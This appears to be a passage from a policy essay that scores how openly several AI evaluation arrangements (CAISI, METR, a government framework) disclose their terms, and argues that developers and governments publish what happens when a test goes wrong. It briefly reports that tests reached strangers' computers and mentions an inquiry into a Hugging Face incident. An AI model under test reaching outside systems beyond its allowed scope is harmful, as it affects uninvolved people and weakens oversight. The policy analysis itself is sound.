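CAISI's agreements do worse, with one full mark and two partial ones. NIST could probably publish a plain summary of any of the seven missing items without endangering security.

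The framework's six partial marks all come from the executive order rather than the framework itself. A company deciding whether to join cannot safely rely on leaks for the rest, because officials can deny a leak or change the rule.

METR's arrangement scores highest, with full marks on seven of the nine items that apply. But METR is unusually open, and because its contracts remain private, it chose what to describe. An evaluator that works as an ordinary vendor might score no better than CAISI. Disclosing terms also does not make them good. The public knows that OpenAI had a broad right to redact the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but a narrower right would have served the public better.

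The public cannot learn from any of the four what happens when a test goes wrong. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic, for instance, describes no formal way to escalate a problem if Anthropic had refused to fix it, although Charnock and colleagues note that the company fixed one flaw within 24 hours. Anthropic has published the practices it now requires of outside testers, which shows that a developer can publish such terms without revealing secrets, but those practices are mostly about preventing accidents. Governments and developers should start with what happens after a test goes wrong because, in the past year, tests reached strangers' computers in Britain and the United States. The people such terms would protect have no other way to learn whether anyone has promised to tell them when a test affects them.
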